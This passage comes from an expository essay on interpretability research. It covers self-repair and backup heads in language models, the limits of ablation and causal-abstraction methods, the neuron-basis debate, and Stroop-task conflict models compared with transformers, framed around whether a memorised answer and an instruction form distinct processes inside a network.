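The loss of 2 is the head's *direct effect*, the change when every other component keeps its original output. The loss of 0.6 is its *total effect*, which also includes how downstream components respond. Logit attribution estimates the direct effect, and ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The difference between the two effects, 1.4 here, is *self-repair*.

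### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) came across self-repair in GPT-2 small while studying how it completes sentences in which one of two names appears twice. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right ending is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average lead was 3.56 logits. Three "name-mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages from similar sentences about other people, the lead fell by only 5%.

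Other heads had compensated, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential *backup heads*. Four of them had already closely resembled name-movers, while the other four had behaved differently, including one that seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

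McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, replaced each layer's output in turn with outputs from other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same share as in the example above.

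Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models processed ordinary text. They found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several model families, but it was partial, and the amount varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted better without the head.

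### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair involves no other component. Removing a head usually makes the final vector a little shorter, so normalisation divides what remains by a smaller number. If this raises every remaining logit by 2%, "fonder" ends up at 12.24 instead of 12. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the repair, which would be less (0.42 logits instead of 0.6 in the example). Either way, it matters little when comparing two words, because the logit of "heavy" also rises to 12.24, level with "fonder".

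Other repair comes from components that had been opposing the removed one. Copy-suppression heads, for example, have less to suppress once an earlier prediction is gone. In the Mary-and-John task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair by later heads to the two copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small. This figure comes from one narrow task, and it can't be added to the 30% for normalisation because the two are shares of different totals. Backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name-movers are copying it. When the name-movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it.

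The same numbers can therefore have two explanations. If a later part normally subtracts 1.4 in response to the head's 2, the head's net contribution was only 0.6, and the ablation measured it correctly. In that case, the intact model also contained opposed contributions, as the competing-processes view predicts. If a backup adds 1.4 only after the head is removed, the head contributed the full 2 on the original run, and nothing opposed it.

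Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one, the release of opposition that was already present. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to their values for the opposite statement, and measured the contributions of 81 later directions at each step.

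As the main signal weakened, the contributions of 68 of the 81 directions changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those increased. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that switches on only after a failure should instead contribute nothing extra at first and then rise.

This is good evidence against emergency switches in that task. It is weaker evidence that repair always comes from reduced opposition to the answer, because Ahmad and colleagues call any part a "counterweight" if its contribution rises as the signal falls, even if it never opposed the answer. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, as a group, supported the right answer both before and after the name-movers were removed, adding 0.57 to Mary's lead before and 1.68 after.

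Parts of a model also often oppose each other when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining. Since it appears on nearly every token, finding it on a Memo Trap prompt would not be evidence of a conflict over that prompt. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so it can't explain GPT-2's backup heads either.

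### What an ablation can miss

A process can be present in a model even if ablating it changes nothing. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network to find a handwritten character's label earlier in the prompt and repeat it. The second layer had eight attention heads. Accuracy was still about 98% without the strongest head, and removing any other head made almost no difference. The network also scored about 98% with only the strongest head left on, but a researcher who only removed heads one at a time might conclude that none of them did the matching.

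Ablations that change the output are safer evidence than ablations that don't. Li and colleagues improved performance on the Memo Trap by removing attention heads, and any self-repair that restored the familiar ending would have made that improvement smaller.

When a behaviour survives an ablation, either a duplicate or a different process may be producing it. Suppose a model still answers "fonder" after researchers remove a head that retrieves the saying. A second head may retrieve the saying in the same way, or another part may raise the probability of "fonder" because the word often appears near "heart" and "absence". Researchers can test these explanations on other prompts, since a duplicate should also restore other sayings, while a word association should produce "fonder" even in sentences that don't quote the proverb.

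Two apparent rivals may also belong to one distributed process. If one head raises the score for "fonder" and a later head lowers it in proportion, the pair may regulate how confident the model is in that word. Removing the first head helps to distinguish this from a real rivalry. If the later head only offsets the first, its effect should then mostly disappear, whereas a process that supports "heavy" because of the instruction should continue to support it.

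### More realistic ablations and larger sets

One response is to use less artificial interventions. Setting a head's output to zero can put the network in a state that no real text would produce. In one Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last layer could raise the logit of the right word even when the head had been supporting that word. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding normalisation fixed, or patching single paths. These methods remove some artefacts, but McGrath and colleagues inserted activations from real prompts and still found about 70% repair.

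Activation patching has a related problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that its estimate of one component's effect includes interactions with the states of other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original activation and the inserted one, so prompts that differ very little should give cleaner estimates. But researchers can detect some mechanisms only by changing several components together.

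Gong and colleagues look for such mechanisms by removing sets of heads:

1. Remove each candidate head from the intact model and record how much the output changes.
2. Remove the known set, such as the three name-movers.
3. With that set still missing, remove each candidate again.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

This method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed sets of three unrelated heads, causing similar damage, so the method was responding to which heads were missing and not just to how much damage was done. When they removed the name-movers and also held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, Mary's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, which shows that these heads had been doing much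 of the repair.

The method worked less well elsewhere, with an average correlation of only 0.12 between its ranking and the measured repair across four kinds of mechanism. It also needs a known set to start from. Searching without one soon becomes impractical, since even GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Some circuits also seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed whole circuits from four models and found almost no replacement, though its search could have missed a replacement spread across many components.

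### Evidence from training

Researchers can also intervene while a network is learning. Singh and colleagues retrained their network with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, once for each head. Every version learned the task, but more slowly than the full network, so the extra heads helped with learning but were unnecessary for the final performance. This is one reason why a trained network might contain duplicate heads.

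The heads that do a job can also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that two of the strongest induction heads in OLMoE had almost entirely stopped acting as induction heads by the end of training. In a tiny Pythia model, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that removing two heads together early in training did much more damage than removing either one alone. By the end, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both. So an ablation may reveal a backup head at one stage of training but not at another.

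In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues report the training result closest to a conflict between prompt and memory. They trained small networks on characters whose labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could either copy a label from the prompt or recall it. To tell which it did, they swapped the labels in the prompt. Early in training the network gave the label paired with the character in the prompt, but later it gave the remembered label, as long as that label appeared somewhere in the prompt.

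The two strategies used nearly the same second-layer heads. The first layer changed, as heads that had attended to the previous token came to attend to their own position. Copying also depended on the slower strategy, because it could emerge quickly only if the shared heads were developing for both. The two strategies favoured different answers, and one eventually displaced the other, so they should not be treated as a single process. They should not be treated as separate modules either, because ablating the second layer would have damaged both.

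*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) changes the training signal to suppress copying throughout training. A similar experiment could prevent a model from memorising proverbs and test whether it then followed the Memo Trap instruction. But a model trained without one process may develop another in its place, so we might learn little from the experiment about how the original model worked.

### Redundancy in living systems

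Redundancy is a weak objection to distinct processes. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other can usually keep the person healthy. This doesn't show that the first kidney did nothing, or that filtering blood and breathing are the same process. Singh and colleagues (2024) note that redundancy is common in neuroscience too.

Overlap, where one part does both of the jobs that were supposed to be separate, is a more serious objection than redundancy, where several parts can do the same job. Li and colleagues, for example, found heads that supported the prompt's answer in one case and opposed it in another. Removing such a part weakens both sides, which makes it harder to say that one process beat the other.

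Redundancy makes a single head a poor candidate for a whole process. If the model has a memory process, several heads may be able to carry it out, so it could survive the loss of any one of them. But the claim that such a process exists can't be refuted if its proponents attribute every override that survives the removal of heads to an unseen backup. To make the claim testable, they would have to name the backup heads in advance and predict that removing them along with the original heads will stop the override without destroying the model's ability to follow the instruction.

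## When do two processes in one network count as distinct?

Researchers would have good evidence of two processes if they could stop an override without destroying the model's ability to follow the instruction. The reasoning comes from the *interventionist* theory of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. In this theory, one thing causes another if some change to the first would change the second, provided that the change affects the second only through the first. Two causes are distinct if someone could, at least in principle, change each without changing the other.

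The one-distribution view is right that the probabilities of "fonder" and "heavy" don't count as separate causes, because one word can gain probability only if others lose it. But a researcher can raise one word's logit without changing the other's, and it may also be possible to change whatever produces one logit without changing whatever produces the other.

Distinct processes can affect each other. Removing the parts of GPT-2 that predict "love" makes its copy-suppression head less active, but only because the head's input changes. The head still responds to any given input in the same way.

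Distinctness can also be a matter of degree. Suppose removing one set of heads lowers the logit of "fonder" by 4 and that of "heavy" by 0.4, while removing another set lowers the logit of "heavy" by 3 and that of "fonder" by 0.2. Most people would accept calling these two processes. If removing the first set lowered both logits by 4, calling it the memory process would be misleading.

Carl Craver's 2007 *mutual manipulability* criterion tests whether something is part of a mechanism at all. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and vice versa. Cutting a computer's power stops the model, but the power supply fails the test because a new instruction doesn't alter the voltage. The fan speeds up when the model runs, but it fails too because slowing it slightly doesn't change the next word. To test an attention head, researchers would ablate it and check whether the output changes,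 then vary the task and check whether the head's activity changes.

Yetman uses Craver's idea to say when an internal state represents something. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so the map doesn't represent the ink. Likewise, an internal state doesn't represent information that a probe can read from it but the network never uses.

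### Causal abstraction

These tests apply to one part at a time. *Causal abstraction* tests a whole explanation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021 and later developed a general theory. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the method runs roughly like this:

1. Write down a simple causal model of how the network might do the task. This *high-level model* has an input, an output and a few variables in between, with a rule for computing each one.
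2. Align each variable with some of the network's activations, using different activations for different variables.
3. Choose two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. In the high-level model, compute one variable from the source, insert its value into the run on the base, and note the output.
4. Do the same in the network with the aligned activations. This is an *interchange intervention*.
5. Repeat for many pairs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the network's output is the one that the high-level model predicts.

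The fourth step is activation patching with a prediction to check the result against. The second step makes the method relevant to distinctness, because a high-level model with separate variables for the remembered answer and the prompt's answer can succeed only if researchers can find separate places for them in the network.

### Two models of an override

Two models could explain the Memo Trap. The *switch model* has three variables: a memory answer that depends on the opening of the saying, a prompt answer that depends on the instruction, and a switch that selects one of them. The *task model* has two: the task the network has inferred, and a single answer computed from the task and the prompt. Both models can give the same output for every prompt, so we need interventions to tell them apart.

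The base prompt asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and supplies "Absence makes the heart grow". In this case, the network follows the instruction and writes "heavy". The source prompt asks for a quote ending in "silence" and supplies "Actions speak louder than", but the network overrides the instruction and writes "words".

| Value copied from the source into the base | Switch model predicts | Task model predicts |
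|---|---|---|
| The switch, or the task | "fonder" | "fonder" |
| The memory answer | "heavy" | No such variable |
| The prompt answer | "silence" | No such variable |
| The single answer | No such variable | "words" |

The two models predict different results when the prompt answer is copied from one run into another. In the switch model, the source run contains "silence" as the prompt answer, but the network does not write it. Copying that answer into a run where the switch favours the prompt should make the network write "silence", which it wrote in neither original run. In the task model, no combination of copied variables produces "silence".

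Researchers would do better to copy activations from the last position in a late layer than from the word "silence" in an early layer. Copying from the early layer would amount to editing the instruction, and any network that follows instructions would then write "silence". The late-layer activations might still reflect the wording of the instruction instead of a candidate answer. Researchers could control for this by describing the word without using it, for instance by asking for a quote that ends in the opposite of "noise".

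The table also shows that both models predict the same result from swapping an instruction's representation, so the swap Minder and colleagues did doesn't decide between the two models.

A high accuracy score can hide the difference too. Suppose the network follows the task model, and a researcher tests the switch model on 1,000 pairs, swapping the switch in 800 and the prompt answer in 200. The switch model would still score at least 80%, even though the network contains no separate prompt answer. Researchers therefore need to report the score for each variable separately.

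Both models are simplifications because in each, one answer wins outright. If the network adds up support for several words, a better high-level model would have variables for how much support each word gets, and researchers would have to compare logits as well as the top word.

### Searching for directions

A variable does not have to correspond to particular neurons, so *distributed alignment search*, also from Geiger and colleagues, looks for directions in a layer's activation space. It learns a rotation of the layer's activations, so that each new coordinate can mix many neurons. It then swaps some of the new coordinates between two runs and rotates the result back.

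Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1 on the base and 1 and 5 on the source, and the network encodes the task in their sum and the topic in their difference. The base then has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, while the source has a sum of 6 and a difference of −4. Swapping only the sum into the base gives a sum of 6 and a difference of 2, so the neurons become 4 and 2. Swapping either neuron alone would have changed the topic as well as the task.

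Researchers decide in advance how many coordinates each variable gets. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the swaps produce the outputs the high-level model predicts. The researchers measure accuracy on pairs held out of the search.

### Directions that the network does not use

The search rewards any swap that produces the right output, even if it relies on a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2023.

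Suppose a layer has two directions. The first has the value 1 if the prompt contains an instruction about the ending and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second has the value 0 on every ordinary prompt, but pushing the activations along it makes the network write "heavy". The base prompt has no instruction, so it is at (−1, 0), and the source prompt has one, so it is at (1, 0). If the search picks the diagonal between the two directions, replacing the base's coordinate along that diagonal with the source's adds 1 to both values and moves the base to (0, 1). The second direction is now active, so the network writes "heavy". The researchers appear to have found where the network represents the instruction, but they have only combined a direction that no later layer uses with one that is inactive on ordinary prompts.

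Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a real representation can lie partly along directions that have no effect on later layers. An intervention that changes activations along such directions is therefore not necessarily an illusion.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that both directions can be in use. One can separate the inputs while the other steers the output, for different reasons, and a linear map can connect them. In Pythia-1b, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control the number of the verb, so that the model favoured "are" after "The woman next to the counter", although English has no such rule and the model doesn't normally follow one. The map they used was only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

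Another case is more worrying because it looked plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and the same kind of map found a variable for carrying the one, which passed the interchange test. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. They acknowledge that self-repair could explain some of this. They also found that the direction separating the prompts was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions were not at right angles for subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute.

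An apparent switch between memory and prompt could be an artifact of this kind. One direction might vary with the instruction while another raises the probability of "heavy" for unrelated reasons. Swapping values would then reliably change the output, even though the network has no such switch outside the experiment.

### Maps that fit anything

The problem gets worse if the map can be nonlinear instead of just a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that an unrestricted map can align essentially any algorithm with any network that does the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that produce it. A complicated enough map can then, in effect, recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to give that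 result. The switch model and the task model could therefore both score 100% on the same network.

They also tested this on the Mary-and-John task, where flexible maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained Pythia models with random weights. But on a different task in a small network, accuracy for one of three algorithms stayed near 50%, which the researchers attributed to a map that was too small.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. On the Mary-and-John task, the score of a linear map roughly followed the network's own improvement during training, as one would hope. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. The parasite features also show that linear maps can mislead.

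Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard. The flexible map's accuracy was low on test sentences containing names that had not appeared in training. A map that captured how the network tracks the two people should have worked for new names too. For the Memo Trap, researchers could find their directions using proverbs and test them on song titles, or on instructions that specify the last word in another way.

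### Several explanations of one behaviour

Even a well-behaved method may support more than one explanation of the same network. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to check every possible explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests in a single network. The number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size.

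*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does keeping only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help us choose, since the two are the same size. But if we set X to 0 and force B to 1, the output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only A can't explain. Forcing A to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only B. The right explanation includes both parts, and intervening on one part at a time is enough to show this.

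Larger models have the same problem, though researchers disagree about how serious it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuits were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices of method and found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons and found that alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This makes overrides harder to study, because the model is probably unsure in many of them.

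Results from one network may also not hold for another that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to determine whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were always correct, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

Despite these findings, the question of distinctness can still be answered. If every explanation that survives the tests contains two processes that can be changed separately, then there are two processes, even if nobody can say exactly which attention heads belong to each. The question is difficult when one surviving explanation has two processes and another has one.

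### Are neurons the natural units?

Much of the freedom in these methods comes from choosing directions. If a network's neurons were meaningful units, researchers could skip the search for a rotation, but they would still have to decide which neurons to group.

Most researchers long thought that neurons were too muddled for this. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that view but rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative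 side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says that the figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they considered, chosen separately for each piece of text, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated roles. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

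Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of *MIT Technology Review* coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons overall. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

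In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its effect on the output is clear, but it helps recall two unrelated facts. A neuron that promotes "heavy" could likewise help the model both follow an instruction and recall a phrase. Neurons that each contribute a single concept would make processes easier to trace, but they wouldn't guarantee that the processes are separate.

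Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons were generally related to the fact. A memory process would then be a large group of readable neurons rather than a single one.

The debate also concerns only MLP neurons, while most evidence about overrides comes from attention heads and directions in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream to be compressed even if the neurons are not. If so, the directions researchers steer along could still mix unrelated features.

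### Tests for distinctness

These arguments suggest five tests for whether an override involves two distinct processes. Existing studies satisfy parts of these tests, but in different models and on different tasks.

1. *Can researchers weaken each process and leave the other working?* Li and colleagues managed something like half of this on the Memo Trap. But some of the heads they studied changed sides between prompts, and in V-Steer the same heads carried both requests.
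2. *Does an answer that lost still work as an answer when moved to another prompt?* Rana's logit-lens results come closest, but they show only that one can read a forbidden word partway through the network, not that it would win if someone copied it into a different run.
3. *Does the model rely on the proposed process when nobody is intervening?* Shih and colleagues' swaps of naturally occurring values suggest that their direction had a real but partial role.
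4. *Does the explanation hold for new kinds of prompt?* The record here is poor. Jin and colleagues' heads did not transfer reliably to new subjects, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes did not transfer reliably to new categories of conflict.
5. *Does a model with two processes predict interventions better than a model with one, when researchers give both the same freedom to fit the network?* Good predictions are not enough, since one process could satisfy Bigelow and colleagues' formula as well as two. Copying the losing "silence" into another run would be a fairer contest, because the switch model and the task model disagree about the result.

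## Do models of the Stroop task show literal conflict in one network?

Psychologists have built small neural networks to explain why people struggle to hold back a habit. Because they designed the networks, they know what each part does and can say exactly what "conflict" refers to.

Most of these networks simulate the Stroop task, which J. Ridley Stroop published in 1935. When a person has to name the ink colour of the word GREEN printed in red, the right answer is "red" and the prepotent response is "green". Psychologists call such an item *incongruent*, and they call RED printed in red *congruent*.

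Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, summarise the human results. People take about 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a colour word and 550 to 650 milliseconds to name a colour. A conflicting word slows colour naming by about 100 milliseconds, while a matching word speeds it up by 20 to 50. The ink colour has almost no effect on reading. Colour fails to interfere with reading even when it appears 400 milliseconds before the word, so the faster speed of reading does not by itself explain the asymmetry.

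Practice affects interference more than speed alone does. Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. At first, a conflicting ink colour slowed naming the shapes, but the shapes had no effect on naming the ink. After 20 days of practice, the pattern had reversed. So whether a skill is the weaker or stronger habit can depend on the task it competes with.

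### Two pathways and a task signal

Cohen and colleagues built a network in which a colour pathway and a word pathway lead to the same two response units, "red" and "green". They trained it on words ten times as often as on colours, so the word pathway developed stronger connections. None of the training examples combined a word with a colour, so none contained a conflict.

Two *task units*, one for naming colours and one for reading, represent the instruction. The units in the middle of each pathway have a built-in bias of −4, which makes them unresponsive. Switching on a task unit cancels this bias by giving every middle unit in its pathway the same boost, so the task unit carries no information about which answer is right.

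Suppose the task is to name the ink and the stimulus is GREEN in red ink. The middle unit for the colour red receives an input of 2.20, which the network's activation function, 1 / (1 + exp(−input)), turns into 0.90. The unit for the word GREEN receives 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, which becomes 0.20, so the instruction has reduced the word's activation but not eliminated it.

To see the effect on the answer, suppose that the word pathway's connections to the response units have a strength of 2.5 and the colour pathway's 1.25. Each middle unit excites its own response and inhibits the other. (These two strengths are only for illustration.)

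| Stimulus | Colour's input to "red" | Word's input to "red" | Activation of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ink, no word | 1.0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| RED in red ink | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.82 |
| GREEN in red ink | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| GREEN in red ink, task unit at a quarter of its strength | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.47 |

In the full model, activation builds up over time and the network responds once it has accumulated enough evidence for one answer, so lower activation means a slower response. The conflicting word lowers the right response's activation by 0.11, while the matching word raises it by only 0.09 because the activation function flattens out as it rises. This helps to explain why people show more interference than facilitation. If the task is to read the word, the same calculation gives the right response an activation of 0.90 without a conflicting colour and 0.88 with one.

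The last row is an instruction override, in which "red" falls to 0.47, "green" rises to 0.53, and the network gives the habitual answer. In the paper's standard simulation, the word only delays the right answer, but another simulation shows that colour naming needs a stronger task signal when the competing process is stronger.

Interference arises because two pathways end at the same response units, and no separate component compares the answers or detects errors. The task units work like any other units in the network, and Cohen and colleagues write that attention has no "special status" in it. However, the experimenters switch on the right task unit themselves, and they fixed its connections by hand. The model shows how an instruction can be overridden once the network represents it, but not how a person gets from hearing an instruction to representing it, which a language model also has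 to do.

The model also matches one experimental result poorly. When MacLeod and Dunbar's participants had practised enough for the two skills to be about equally strong, each skill interfered substantially with the other, but the simulation produced only a small amount of interference at that stage.

The two pathways are distinct processes by the interventionist test. Disconnecting the word pathway returns "red" to 0.73 whatever the word is, and the network can still name colours. Disconnecting the colour pathway leaves reading intact. Neither pathway changes what the other does, because activation only flows forward. They make opposed contributions to a shared response, which is the weakest grade of competition described earlier.

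### A network that measures its own conflict

People concentrate harder when a task turns out to be difficult, so something has to register the difficulty. The earlier model left open how this happens. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) took up the question in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*. They argue that without an answer, control remains a homunculus, a little person in the head who somehow knows when to step in.

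They proposed that the brain measures conflict and strengthens control when conflict is high. By conflict they mean that incompatible representations are active at the same time. In a network, incompatible units are those that inhibit each other, so for two response units they could use a simple product:

conflict = −(weight between the units) × activation of one × activation of the other

With a weight of −1 between the two response units, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. If only one unit is active, the conflict is zero. If both are at 0.9, the conflict is 0.81, because both responses then have strong support.

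The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had earlier suggested measuring conflict by multiplying the average activation by the entropy, a measure of how evenly activation is spread. Entropy alone would not distinguish two units at 0.5 from two at 0.9. The same problem arises in measuring conflict from a language model's output. If "fonder" and "heavy" each have a probability of 50%, both could have strong support inside the network, or neither. The logits can't be used to determine which, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

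The product also doesn't show which answer is right. If we treat the Memo Trap probabilities of 88% and 12% as activations, the conflict is only 0.11. A monitor of this kind would respond most when the two answers are about equally likely, and least to confident overrides. This matters less in people, because the right response often continues to build up after the wrong one has begun, so conflict peaks just after the error.

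Botvinick and colleagues modeled the Stroop task with a later version of the 1990 network, in which the layers send activation in both directions and the response units inhibit each other. They added a unit that calculates conflict in the response layer. This unit was most active on incongruent trials. Brain scans also show more activity on these trials in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe. Weakening the task signal raised the conflict further, so high conflict is a reasonable sign that control is too weak.

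They then connected the measure back to the task unit:

next control = λ × current control + (1 − λ) × (α × conflict + β)

Here α and β are scaling constants, and λ determines how slowly control changes. In the Stroop simulation λ was 0.95, so the latest trial supplied only 5% of the new value and control built up over many trials. Like people, the network showed less interference when incongruent trials were common. A similar network, with λ at 0.5, simulated a related task in which people report the middle letter of a row and ignore its neighbours. It reproduced *conflict adaptation*, the finding that people cope better with an incongruent trial if the previous one was also incongruent.

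Some psychologists think that learning explains these effects without any adjustment of control. When incongruent trials are common, GREEN may appear mostly in red ink, so people can learn to say "red" when they see GREEN. Conflict adaptation could also arise because a word or colour repeats from one trial to the next. Researchers have designed experiments in which the distracting feature doesn't predict the answer and nothing repeats between neighbouring trials, and several still found conflict adaptation. That is good evidence that people adjust control, but it doesn't prove that a measurement of conflict triggers the adjustment, since something else about a hard trial, such as the time it takes, could also trigger it.

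### Comparison with a transformer

| Feature | Cohen and colleagues' model | Botvinick and colleagues' Stroop model | Transformer language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pathways | Yes, up to the response units | Yes, but the layers also feed back | Partly, with much sharing |
| Task signal | Set by the experimenters | Adjusted by conflict | Computed from the prompt |
| Inhibition of a rival | One-way | Mutual | One-way, from later layers |
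| Loops before a response | No | Yes | Not within one token |
| Measured conflict signal | No | Yes | None established |
| Adjustment afterwards | No | Yes | Some behavioural evidence |

The task signal is the part of the Stroop models that most closely matches what happens in language models. Minder and colleagues found a direction in Llama that switches the model between relying on its memory and relying on the prompt. This direction plays much the same role as a task unit, except that training produced it. The pathways match less well. In V-Steer, for example, the same attention heads carried both the developer's request and the user's, whereas the word and colour pathways stay separate until the response.

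A network with loops can take more steps on a hard item. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2025) simulates the task with units that inhibit one another repeatedly until the uncertainty falls below a threshold. All the congruent answers and 83% of the incongruent ones were correct, and the correct incongruent answers took about 55 more steps than the congruent ones. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't add steps for a difficult token.

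A transformer does have a loop between tokens, through the text it has written. Later positions can also attend to internal states at earlier ones, but information in those states can only move up through the layers. If two answers conflict in layer 25, the conflict can affect layer 26 and above when the model computes the next token, but it can reach layer 16 only through the words the model has written. In Botvinick and colleagues' model, feedback runs from the response layer back to the task units. In a transformer, the equivalent would have to go through the text or act on a task signal in later layers.

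### Language models on the Stroop task

*CogBattery* (July 2026) gave 54 open-weight models the text version of the task described earlier. A conflicting word lowered the models' accuracy by 32 percentage points more than it lowered people's. On incongruent items, the models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. About five in six of the models' errors were this word, which the instruction had told them to ignore.

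The size of the excess in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 8.9 points in one place and 4.3 in another, and the interval for the smaller figure includes zero. Across all the models, the trend with model size was not statistically reliable. In a go/no-go task, the nine large models never responded when they should have held back, while people did so 21% of the time.

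These results show that models can follow the wrong cue, but they are weak evidence of a human-like conflict between reading and colour naming. The text version of the task replaces the ink with a written colour label, so a model has to read both the word and the colour. The text version also has no time pressure, and the people in the comparison did the original task with coloured ink.

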